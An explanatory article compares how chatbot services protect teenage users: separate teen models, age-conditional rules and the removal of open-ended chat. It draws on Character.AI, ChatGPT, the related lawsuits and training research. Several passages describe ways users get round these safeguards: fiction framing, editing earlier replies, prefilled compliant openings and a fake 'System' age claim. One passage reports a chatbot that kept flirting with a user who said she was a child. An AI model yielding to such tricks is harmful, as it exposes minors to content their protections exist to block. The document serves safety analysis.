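# Separate Teen Models, Age-Specific Rules in One Model, and the Removal of Open-Ended Chat for Minors

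## Three ways to treat under-18 users differently

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to continue whatever text they receive. More than 70% of US teenagers turn to AI chatbots for companionship, according to a 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media (cited in Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*). OpenAI and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, both admitted users from the age of 13. Since late 2024, both companies have begun to offer under-18s a different service from the one adults get.

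Companies have used three main designs. A teen-tuned model is a separately trained version of the chatbot's model that the service gives only to users it treats as under 18. An age-conditional policy is a set of rules that a single model shared with adults applies only when the service indicates that the user is or may be a minor. Other services limit minors to narrower features and remove open-ended chat, in which users can type anything and the conversation has no fixed end.

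### The path of a message

Before a user's message reaches any model, the service assigns the account to an age group based on an age signal, which can be a stated age, an estimate or an ID check. In 2024 Character.AI relied on the age users gave and blocked those who failed the age question from trying again, a spokesperson told CBS News for *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. OpenAI uses age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from account data and behaviour. Ortutay reported that one factor is the type of question a user asks. The signal usually belongs to the account, so an error affects every later message until someone corrects it.

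Next, the service places instructions that the user normally does not see, called the system prompt, before the conversation. These can state that the user is a minor and list the rules that apply. The model reads the instructions and the user's words as one run of text. It is trained to give the instructions priority, but no mechanical barrier separates them from the user's words, and a cleverly worded message can sometimes override the rules.

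The trained model then produces an answer. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters. Training on a main text corpus first sets these parameters, and developers then adjust them in post-training by demonstrating or rewarding the responses they want. The parameters normally stay fixed while people chat, so post-training can make a model cautious in every conversation, even when the instructions don't mention caution. A teen rule that exists only in the instructions no longer applies if a software fault leaves them out.

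Content classifiers are programs, separate from the chat model and usually smaller, that score text for particular material, such as sexual content or signs of self-harm. A service can run them on the user's message before the model sees it, on the answer before the user sees it, or on both. It can then block the text, end the chat or display a crisis line. A service can also use different classifiers depending on the user's age. Character.AI's community guidelines, which ConductAtlas reproduces with commentary, describe "additional and more conservative classifiers" for under-18s.

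Companies can also treat minors differently through product features, such as break reminders, time limits, parental alerts, and the choice of characters on offer. ChatGPT's teen version lets parents with linked accounts set hours when their child cannot use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Open-ended chat is also a product feature, and a company can remove it for minors.

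Model-level behaviour is what the model does without outside filters, while classifiers and product features are system-level safeguards. The distinction matters when reading test results, because a model that answers badly in a laboratory may be deployed with a classifier that blocks the answer, and a product may behave well mainly because of its classifier.

### Where each design acts

With a teen-tuned model, the service uses an age signal to send minors' messages to a model with different parameters. An age-conditional policy keeps every user on the same parameters but changes the instructions based on age, usually with some post-training so that the model responds appropriately when the instructions say, for example, that a user is 15. Removing open-ended chat changes the product so that minors can't send free-form messages, and the service therefore doesn't need a model that answers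 them well.

| Design | What changes for minors | What stays shared with adults | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen-tuned model | The model's parameters, through separate post-training | Often the model before post-training, and much of the app | A correct age signal; upkeep of a second model whenever the adult one changes |
| Age-conditional policy | The rules the model applies | The parameters, including any weakness in them | A correct age signal that actually reaches the model; a model that keeps to the rules throughout a conversation |
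| Removal of open-ended chat | The features on offer | Possibly the models behind the features that remain | A correct age signal; remaining features that do not let free-form chat back in |

All three approaches depend on the service identifying a user's age. If it mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, that user gets the adult model, adult rules, and open-ended chat, however good the teen version is.

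Companies combine these designs with one another and with system-level safeguards. Character.AI's separate teen model came with stricter classifiers, and the company's guidelines also limit teenagers to a narrower set of characters. So a fall in harmful answers after such a launch would not, by itself, show that the new model caused it.

A product's name is little help in working out which design a company has chosen. "ChatGPT for Teens" sounds like a separate model, and Ortutay calls it a version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't state whether teenagers' messages go to separately trained parameters. It calls the product an "experience" and describes a mix of model protections and product interventions. Some details hint at a shared model. OpenAI bases the protections on under-18 principles in the Model Spec, its general rules for model behavior, and reports its under-18 test results in its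 models' system cards (safety reports). Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* describes a chatbot "more strongly instructed" not to suggest that it has feelings. These details are consistent with an age-conditional policy, but also with a teen-tuned model trained on the same principles.

A school or regulator judging the product should therefore ask OpenAI whether teenagers use the adult model or a separate one. If they share the adult model, each update to it also changes the teen product, and somebody has to retest it. If they have a separate model, tests of the adult one are weak evidence about what a teenager will see.

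### How the designs came into use

Character.AI announced on December 12, 2024 that teenagers and adults would use separate language models. The company had developed the teen model within the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). A spokesperson described the model to CBS News as "more conservative".

Character.AI relied mainly on its separate teen model for less than a year. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. It first limited them to two hours a day, with the limit to shrink over the following weeks, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company attributed the decision partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats with AI characters. It was also facing several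 lawsuits. The decision shows that Character.AI no longer wanted to rely on a safer model, but it is weak evidence of how often that model failed.

OpenAI instead added guidance for teenagers to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, published on December 18, 2025, set out principles for users aged 13 to 17, called the U18 principles. The Model Spec's general principles still applied to both adults and teenagers, and the new text explained how to apply them to teenagers. OpenAI already applied content protections to users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up, and it had added parental controls in September 2025. When it published the U18 principles, it was in the early stages of introducing age prediction, and it committed to giving people the U18 experience when it was not confident of their age.

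ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18, 2026. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The launch covered free and paid personal plans worldwide, with full availability in Australia due on September 8, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, defended the approach to Axios by arguing that teenagers without a safe space for AI will go to a less safe model. Character.AI had by then reached the opposite conclusion and closed open-ended chat to teenagers, but a platform built around talking to characters carries different risks from a general assistant that helps with algebra.

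### The Setzer and Raine lawsuits

Each company was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death when it made these changes. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide earlier that year. She alleged that he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with one of its chatbots and had withdrawn from sports and the people around him. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

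The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling decided whether the case could continue, and the plaintiffs had not yet had to prove their allegations. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, described the ruling as finding that the plaintiffs had "sufficiently alleged" Google's knowledge and assistance.

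Garcia and all the defendants agreed to settle, according to a filing of January 7, 2026, and the defendants also settled four other cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. That period ended in April 2026. The settlement leaves no finding on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

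Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on August 26 of that year, alleging that ChatGPT had become his suicide coach and had systematically isolated him from his family. OpenAI disputes this. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company says Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years, had sought advice from several other sources, and had tricked ChatGPT by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

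On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge joined the Raine case with eleven other suits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a judge took over the joint proceeding, and it did not rule on fault. By mid-October 2026, the lawyers behind four new suits expected them to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Most of the people in the original eight cases were adults, whom no measure for teenagers would have reached. Only Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, aged 17, were minors, according to the plaintiffs' motion, which The Volokh Conspiracy summarises in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

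We can't learn much about the designs in use today from either boy's death, because Setzer died before Character.AI had a teen model and Raine died before OpenAI published its U18 principles. A newer suit is more relevant because it concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on April 22, 2026, four months after those principles appeared. His parents allege that over about three months ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism, although it had information that he was 15, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If the case produces evidence, it would be worth checking whether his account was under the U18 rules at all, because inadequate rules would need a different fix from rules that weren't applied.

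### Three tests for comparing the designs

The first test is whether the protection survives jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break the rules it was trained to follow. Disguising questions as fiction, as OpenAI claims Raine did, is a common form. A useful test uses the tricks that teenagers actually try. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, complaining in part that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. Entering a false birth year is not jailbreaking, since the model may still follow its adult rules perfectly.

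Drift is a change in how well a system follows its rules, either within a long conversation or from one model version to the next. The Setzer and Habib complaints both describe months of exchanges. A test that sends one dangerous question to a fresh chat would miss a gradual decline over that time. If the company has replaced the model since last spring, a test from then doesn't show how well the new one follows its rules.

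A service that misjudges a user's age may treat a minor as an adult or an adult as a minor. OpenAI applies the U18 experience when in doubt, which reduces the first error but increases the second. Adults placed there by mistake can verify their age to get out. Even when users state their age honestly, a service may not act on it. In 2025, an adult reporter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child. According to Nolan, the chatbot continued to flirt with her.

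## Training a separate model for teenagers

A company that wants a model for teenagers will usually post-train a copy of a model that already writes well, because training a new one from scratch costs far more. Character.AI developed its teen model in about a month, which suggests that it retuned an existing model, though the company didn't confirm this.

### The steps

The developer can copy either a raw model, which has only been trained on its main text corpus, or the finished adult chatbot. Copying the finished chatbot saves work, but the copy starts with every habit the company trained into it, including flirting during role-play. The choice of starting model also affects how well the tuning works. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes experiments in giving models a lasting character. Qwen models had more rigid built-in personalities than Llama or Gemma models and were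 harder to change. A developer would do well to try the teen tuning on more than one starting model before choosing one.

The developer next writes a policy precise enough that two people judging the same reply would usually agree. "Avoid romantic content" is too vague, because it could cover both a 15-year-old's request for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* and a request for a role-play in which the chatbot is their boyfriend. Dominic Perella, then Character.AI's acting chief executive, thought some personal conversations could be good for users, and in TechCrunch's *Amid lawsuits and criticism, Character AI unveils new safety tools for teens* he gave the examples of rehearsing a difficult talk with a parent and talking about coming out. So the policy has to list what the model should answer as well as what it should decline. Otherwise the model may avoid any conversation that mentions love.

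The developer then collects examples of wanted and unwanted replies, written by people or by a model. In the method that Interconnects describes, the developer gives the model a list of principles, asks it to talk through scenarios, and trains it on its own answers. For a teen model, the principles would be the teen policy. The examples need to include long exchanges as well as single questions, because a role-play can turn romantic gradually. They also need to include harmless requests that look like forbidden ones.

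Real teenagers' chats would be the most realistic training data, but they are risky to use. According to Ars Technica's *Character.AI steps up teen safety after bots allegedly caused suicide, self-harm*, families suing Character.AI objected to the company training on their children's chats and asked courts to order it to delete the model.

There are two common ways to tune on these examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model a prompt with the wanted reply and adjusts the parameters to make that reply more probable. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. In a popular version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer adjusts the parameters to minimise this quantity:

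−log σ( β × [ log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) ] )

Here w is the wanted reply and l is the unwanted one. π is the probability of a reply under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the unchanged starting copy. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting copy. The quantity falls as the wanted reply becomes more likely, relative to the unwanted one, than it was in the starting copy. The training therefore changes the odds between the two replies but doesn't delete the unwanted one. Interconnects reports using DPO first and supervised fine-tuning afterwards.

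The developer also adds classifiers for the user's messages and the model's replies, and sets the score above which the service blocks the text. Some models have part of this built in. Blockchain.News reports that Character.AI's in-house Kaiju models had an optional component that judged the safety of inputs, and that the company tuned the models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from user feedback. This report is the closest thing to a public account of Character.AI's training process, but it describes the Kaiju family in general and doesn't mention a teen version.

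Once the model is ready, the servers need a rule that sends teen accounts to it. The rule also has to cover less obvious cases, such as voice calls, regenerated replies and the backup that takes over when the teen model is overloaded. If the backup is the adult model, teenagers lose the protection whenever it takes over. The routing also depends on accurate ages, and Ars Technica pointed out that in December 2024 a child could get around it by lying at sign-up.

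When the base model changes, the developer has to repeat much of this work. The policy and examples can be reused, but the tuned parameters can't, because they are adjustments to one particular network. A base can go out of date quickly. In August 2024, Character.AI said it saw an advantage in using more third-party models alongside its own, which would free resources for post-training (quoted in Willison, 2024). By 2025 it was moving towards open-source models, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*. A teen model tuned on an in-house base in 2024 would have needed rebuilding to follow that move.

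### What Character.AI announced

Before launching its teen model, Character.AI promised one "with stricter guidelines" in a post called "The Next Chapter", which Futurism covered. The December 12, 2024 announcement, quoted by RetailWire, described "two distinct models and user experiences". The company aimed to steer the teen model away from some responses, "reducing the likelihood" that teenagers would encounter sensitive or suggestive content or prompt the model to produce it. It told CBS News that the limits were more conservative "particularly when it comes to romantic content". TechCrunch lists violence as another topic on which the model's responses would be limited.

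Character.AI blamed many bad replies on users who had prompted the chatbot "to try to elicit that kind of response", so it also screened users' messages. TechCrunch wrote that if a message broke the rules, the service would filter the offending language out of the conversation, while CBS News wrote that it would end the conversation. Perhaps the company did both, depending on severity. The difference matters for testing because a teenager whose message is only filtered can rephrase it in the same chat. If the service detected language about suicide or self-harm, it could show a pop-up with details of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline.

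The company also stopped teenagers from editing the chatbot's replies. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* presents this as a way to stop them from getting around the limits on suggestive content. Editing worked because a chatbot has no separate memory of what it wrote. Each time the user sends a message, the service gives the model the text of the conversation so far, and the model continues it. If a teenager changed "she steps back" to "she kisses you", the next reply would continue from the kiss. TechCrunch confirms that the chatbots took users' edits into account in later responses.

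Teenagers also got fewer characters. Users had created hundreds of millions of them, and under Character.AI's terms, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Under-18 narrower Character set restriction* (2026), filters remove those "related to sensitive or mature topics" from teen accounts. The company also promises to block any such character for teenagers if the filters miss it and someone reports it, according to Protect Young Eyes' *Character.AI*, a review for parents. Removing these characters also helps the model avoid such topics, because a character's description is part of the text the model has to continue. A character written as a possessive boyfriend pushes even a cautious model towards romance.

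All this conflicted with the product's purpose. Character.AI's models create fictional worlds, and Perella told Axios that models made for entertainment should be "fun to talk to". A maths tutor can refuse to flirt and still teach just as well, but a character in a love story that refuses will disappoint the user, who may then try to get round the refusal.

### What the company left out

In the passages of the announcement that reporters quoted, and in its later terms and guidelines, Character.AI did not name the base model, describe the training examples or give test scores. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much less often the teen model produced sexual content than the adult one, or how much of any improvement came from the classifiers. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded*, based on outside testing, reported that people could easily get round the teen guardrails.

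Character.AI has published general information about training. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says the company's safety centre covers how it trains its language models. But on June 16, 2026, Character.AI removed a link called "About our Model Training" from the foot of its safety centre, according to ConductAtlas (2026), though the page itself may still exist. A regulator or school that wants to know about the teen model would have to ask Character.AI for the model's training record and test results.

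It is also unclear whether a teen model still runs the features left to minors. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 and launched Stories, in which an AI system guides a branching story and the player makes choices. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* doesn't identify the model behind it. According to ConductAtlas' *Under-18 Restricted AI Model*, the company's guidelines still described the under-18 model in the present tense in May 2026. ConductAtlas also records that the terms of service promise under-18s "a version of our Large Language model". The simplest reading is that a teen model runs Stories, but this wording is weak evidence because companies often leave old text in their policies after a product changes.

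Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and hoped to sell the business by the end of the year. It said it would wind down the platform if no bid allowed it to continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

### What separate parameters buy

The clearest benefit of a separate teen model is that a company can make it stricter without affecting most adults. Any model that declines some requests will sometimes answer requests it should decline and decline requests it should answer. Training against one kind of mistake tends to produce more of the other. A company that serves everyone with one model has to consider users such as a 40-year-old novelist who wants a seduction scene. With a separate model for teenagers, it can accept many wrongly refused love scenes, because those refusals affect only teenagers and adults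 mistaken for teenagers.

A company can set stricter classifier thresholds for teenagers without training a second model. Suppose a classifier scores text from 0 to 1 for sexual content. The service can block replies to adults that score above 0.9 and replies to teenagers that score above 0.4, whichever model wrote them. Separate parameters are needed to change how the model itself determines what to write.

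A separate teen model also has no adult mode for its instructions to switch on. A single model that follows shared principles like OpenAI's, with extra guidance for teenagers, must be capable of both adult and teen behaviour, and it may fall back on adult behaviour if the user's age is missing from its instructions. The equivalent fault with a separate model is a routing error that sends the teenager to the wrong model. Engineers can catch that more easily because the server can log which model answered each message.

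A separate model is also simpler to test. A tester can send thousands of prompts straight to the teen model without pretending to be 14, and a bad answer is a fault in that model. With a shared model, the tester has to check whether the model received the age information and followed it, and whether different wording would have changed the result. A company still needs to test the whole product with teen accounts, because testing the model alone won't reveal a routing error.

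### Why "cannot produce adult content" is too strong

A separate teen model can still produce adult content. Character.AI claimed only to be "reducing the likelihood" of it. The company was right to be cautious, because a copy of a general model has already learned from novels, scripts and forum posts full of romance and sex. Post-training teaches it to decline requests for such content, but most of what it learned earlier remains in the parameters.

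Even if a teen model rarely fails, a teenager who uses it often may see a bad reply. Suppose the model breaks the policy in one reply out of 1,000, and failures are independent. A teenager who receives 200 replies would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing at least one that breaks the policy. Real failures cluster in certain conversations, so most teenagers would see none and a few would see many.

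Experiments suggest that refusal tuning can be shallow, mostly changing how a model begins its replies. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda, Lyu and colleagues gave harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, and inserted the opening of a compliant answer, as though the model had already begun to help. The model went on to give a harmful answer about 42% of the time when they inserted five tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 52% of the time when they inserted ten.

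This is close to what Character.AI's users could do by editing a reply, so the company had good reason to ban editing for teenagers. The researchers partly fixed the problem by retraining the model on examples that start badly and then turn into a refusal, which cut the rate with five inserted tokens to about 3%. The developer of a teen model could do the same with role-plays that have already turned romantic. But the experiment used plainly harmful requests, and a model may find it harder to recognise when to stop a romance that develops gradually.

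The alternative is to remove the unwanted material before the model learns from it. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by existing post-training methods, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

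That is strong evidence that filtering lasts longer than refusal tuning under this kind of attack. But teenagers using an app can't retrain its model, so the result matters more for the company's own later updates, which could weaken refusals by accident. A more relevant finding from the same experiment is that the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the conversation. A teenager who pastes in a page of explicit fiction and asks for the next page would be supplying it in much the same way.

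Romance is also much harder to filter out of training data than weapons biology, because flirting and desire appear throughout ordinary novels, songs and advice columns, while specialised biology is found in a fairly small set of documents. A model that had never read about flirting or desire might write dull fiction and miss the signs that an adult was grooming the user.

Some evidence suggests that filtering can backfire in this way. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes 1-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other ideas, which made it easier to suppress. Once the researchers applied suppression techniques, these models balanced low toxicity and general ability better than models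 trained on clean text alone. The models were small and the study dealt with toxicity, so the result may not carry over to romance. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that the cleanest training data will produce the safest teen model.

For most companies, filtering the main corpus is too expensive because it means training a model from scratch for teenagers alone. A company that builds on someone else's model doesn't control that corpus at all. It can filter the examples it uses in post-training, which is worth doing but doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. A practical teen model is therefore likely to rely on refusal tuning, with classifiers to catch some of what gets through.

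### What a second model costs

A company with two models has to test both every time it changes either. If it updates the adult model six times a year and rebuilds the teen model each time, it has twelve releases to check. The teen tests can't simply reuse the adult pass marks, because the teen policy is different. Someone also has to read the borderline replies.

The company can save money by updating the teen model less often, but then teenagers wait longer for improvements, including safety improvements. For example, a new adult model may be better at detecting that a vague remark about "not being around" could refer to suicide. Teenagers, the users the company most wants to protect, will have the less capable model until the company updates theirs.

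Companies have an economic incentive to delay training a separate model for teenagers. Under-18s made up about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users when it decided to end open-ended chat for them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A team choosing between a feature for 18 million people and a rebuild for 2 million will often choose the feature, unless it is under scrutiny from a regulator or court.

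Teenagers may also get a weaker model. Heavy training on refusals can affect related subjects, so a model that declines sexual role-play may also become evasive about puberty or contraception. The company might also build the teen version on a smaller base model to save money. It isn't clear from Character.AI's public statements whether either happened there. A buyer can check by comparing both models' answers to the same homework and ordinary health questions. If the teen model does much worse, some teenagers will have a reason to lie about their age.

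Better tuning could reduce these drawbacks, but it would not address Character.AI's concern, raised when it removed the chat feature, that open-ended conversation might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

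## Writing age-specific rules into one model

A company that doesn't want to maintain a second model can train one model to apply different rules depending on the user's age. ChatGPT is a good example to study in detail because OpenAI has published the rules it wants ChatGPT to follow with teenagers, their priority relative to other instructions, and brief accounts of the training.

### Telling the model which rules apply

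The service turns its age signal into a condition, such as "apply the under-18 rules", and passes it to the model through a channel that users can't write to. In ChatGPT, this channel depends on message roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. The application assigns these roles, so if a teenager types "System: this user is 25", the model receives those words as a user message and should give them no more authority than anything else the teenager types.

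OpenAI reserves system messages for itself, partly so that it can vary the rules with "characteristics of the user (e.g., age)". For example, data attached to a conversation can instruct the model to apply the Under-18 Principles there, according to the December 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which the Chinese programmers' site CSDN reproduces. This instruction could be a sentence in plain English or a special code. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Model Spec omits such details because they may change even when the intended behaviour doesn't.

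Telling a model that a user is 15 achieves little unless the model has trained with such information. Otherwise, it has to infer how the user's age should change its responses. It would probably get this right for explicit sex, but it might get it wrong for a strict diet plan. That is an ordinary request from an adult, but the plan could be dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder.

### One request with two right answers

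In training, the developer rewards different replies to the same request depending on the age condition. If x is the request, a is the age group and y is the reply, the developer adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of R(x, y, a), with y drawn from π(y | x, a)

R is the score that a person or another model gives the reply under the policy for group a. π is the probability that the chatbot writes y when it receives the request and the age condition. The same parameters produce π for both groups. A company with a separate teen model has two versions of π, and neither needs the input a, because the server has already chosen between them by the user's age.

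Suppose a user writes, "Pretend to be my boyfriend and tell me you've missed me." A grader might score three possible replies as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Reply | Score if the user is an adult | Score if the user is a teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the boyfriend, with nothing explicit | 1.0 | 0 |
| Declines the part and offers to help write a story about a couple | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Refuses and offers nothing else | 0 | 0.4 |

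The bare refusal scores only 0.4 for the teenager because it is safe but unhelpful. Under the adult policy, a reply in which the boyfriend tells the user to stop seeing her friends should also score badly, because OpenAI doesn't want its models to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

If the model ignored the age condition, it would learn to prefer the same reply for everyone. With equal numbers of adult and teenage examples, playing the boyfriend would average 0.5 and offering a story 0.65, so training would push the model to turn adults down as well. If nine examples in ten were for adults, the averages would be 0.9 for playing the boyfriend and 0.37 for offering a story, so training would push the model to play the boyfriend for teenagers too. With these scores, offering a story has the higher average once more than about 41% of the examples are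 for teenagers.

A developer can make the age condition harder for the model to ignore by using matched pairs, in which the same request appears word for word under each one. The condition is then the only information the model can use to predict which reply will score well.

### The Under-18 Principles

In ChatGPT, the U18 Principles supply much of the teenage side of this scoring. OpenAI built them around four commitments:

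- to put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals
- to encourage offline relationships and point teenagers to trusted sources of help
- to treat teenagers like teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults
- to be transparent by setting clear expectations.

These commitments can conflict. If a 16-year-old asks how much alcohol is dangerous, a model that considered only safety might refuse to discuss drinking. That would be condescending and would withhold information that could protect someone at a party. The graders therefore need more detailed guidance than the four commitments provide.

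OpenAI also names the areas in which the model should take extra care:

- self-harm and suicide
- romantic or sexualised role-play
- graphic or explicit content
- dangerous activities and substances
- body image and disordered eating
- requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

The item on secrets applies when, for example, a teenager writes, "Promise you won't tell anyone I've stopped eating." Promising secrecy could make the teenager less likely to tell a parent. In riskier conversations like this, OpenAI wants the model to offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to find trusted help offline. If the danger is imminent, the model should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

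ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* describes the rule on romance as a ban on first-person romantic role-play, even in a fictional or educational framing. The chatbot doesn't speak to the teenager as a partner, but the teenager can still write about romance, which is why the story about a couple gets full marks in the example above.

The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles, and its chief executive, Arthur Evans, encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users. OpenAI's announcement nevertheless describes one set of principles for everyone from 13 to 17. A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old may need quite different answers about dating or alcohol, but classifying users only as minors or adults doesn't distinguish between them.

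### What ChatGPT for Teens added

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it extended the principles beyond role-play. With under-18s, ChatGPT should no longer use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

The additions are harder to train than a rule about role-play because they apply to how the chatbot talks in every conversation. A request to play a boyfriend is a clear cue that a rule applies, but a chatbot could imply that it has feelings without any such cue, for example by opening an algebra session with "I've missed talking to you". The training examples therefore have to include ordinary conversations, and graders have to mark down friendly phrases that they might welcome in a reply to an adult.

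Much of the rest of the launch was product features. If a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, a homework reminder can redirect them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of simply giving the answer. Teenagers or their parents can set Study Hours, when this mode is on by default. OpenAI also added parental notifications about eating disorders and warnings before a teenager shares a sensitive image. A company could add most of these features without retraining its chat model, so they are weak evidence of whether the model follows the U18 Principles.

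### How the rules rank against other instructions

Age-specific rules would be useless if a teenager could switch them off by asking. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by their source and to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict.

| Level | Who sets the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec; no message can override it | A ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction |
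| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or a system message | "Follow the Under-18 Principles in this conversation" |
| Developer | The builder of an app or custom chatbot | "You are a flirtatious pirate" |
| User | The person typing | "Be my boyfriend" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Avoid swearing |

OpenAI counts the U18 Principles among its hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. Hard rules can belong to the root or the system level. The system level seems the better fit, because root rules apply to every copy of a model at all times, while the U18 Principles should apply only in some conversations.

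Under this ranking, if someone builds a custom chatbot inside ChatGPT and instructs it to act as a jealous boyfriend, the U18 Principles should still prevail when a teenager opens it. They should also prevail if a teenager argues that the rules are unfair or claims an emergency. OpenAI instructs its models not to let lower-ranked messages influence how they interpret higher-ranked rules, however moral or logical the argument sounds.

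Quoted text and the chatbot's own earlier replies have no authority. If a role-play has already become romantic, the model shouldn't treat its earlier replies as permission to continue. This is difficult in practice because a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, which is also why users could steer Character.AI's chatbots by editing the chatbots' earlier replies.

Guidelines are much weaker. According to OpenAI, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. If the teen rule on romance were only a guideline, a teenager could lift it the same way by setting a scene from a romantic novel.

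The ranking describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but OpenAI still has to train them to follow it. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. But OpenAI doesn't present these as tests involving teenagers or as tests of the U18 Principles. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, which it usually writes up to three months ahead of what they can do. A newly published teen rule may therefore not yet work in the chatbot a school's students use.

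### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

OpenAI described its teen safety training in two system cards. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers Sol and Luna, two models released in ChatGPT on August 6, OpenAI wrote that it had used "additional safety data" to prevent romantic role-play with teenagers, encouragement of age-restricted challenges, and replies that present the chatbot as a substitute for real relationships. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, OpenAI wrote that it had integrated new safety measures for users under 18 into post-training, and that this gave teen safety "a more robust foundation" and made the model's protections more consistent.

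The two methods may differ less than they sound, because developers normally use extra safety data in post-training. Perhaps OpenAI added the teen examples late in GPT-5.6's training but mixed them into Astra's main post-training. The timing could matter because the experiment by Qi and colleagues showed that refusal training can be shallow. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number of examples, the order of the stages, or how Astra would have behaved without the new teen training. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six U18 test categories, but it is a newer model with other safety improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teen training.

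Neither account lists claiming to have feelings or consciousness among the behaviours OpenAI trained the model to avoid with teenagers. OpenAI's broader work on emotional reliance may cover such claims, but a tester should still check the August 2026 rule directly, for example by asking the chatbot during an ordinary homework session whether it enjoys talking to the user.

OpenAI still doesn't state in either card whether adults and teenagers share one set of parameters, but the cards add to the signs that they do. OpenAI describes Astra as a single model that applies the teen boundaries "when a user is known or predicted to be under 18". It also ran the U18 tests "with U18 protections in place", which suggests that it can turn those protections on and off for the same model. OpenAI (2025) says that under-18s go to "a more protected version of ChatGPT", which could mean a separate model or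 the same model with different instructions and filters. A shared model is therefore more likely, though this is an inference.

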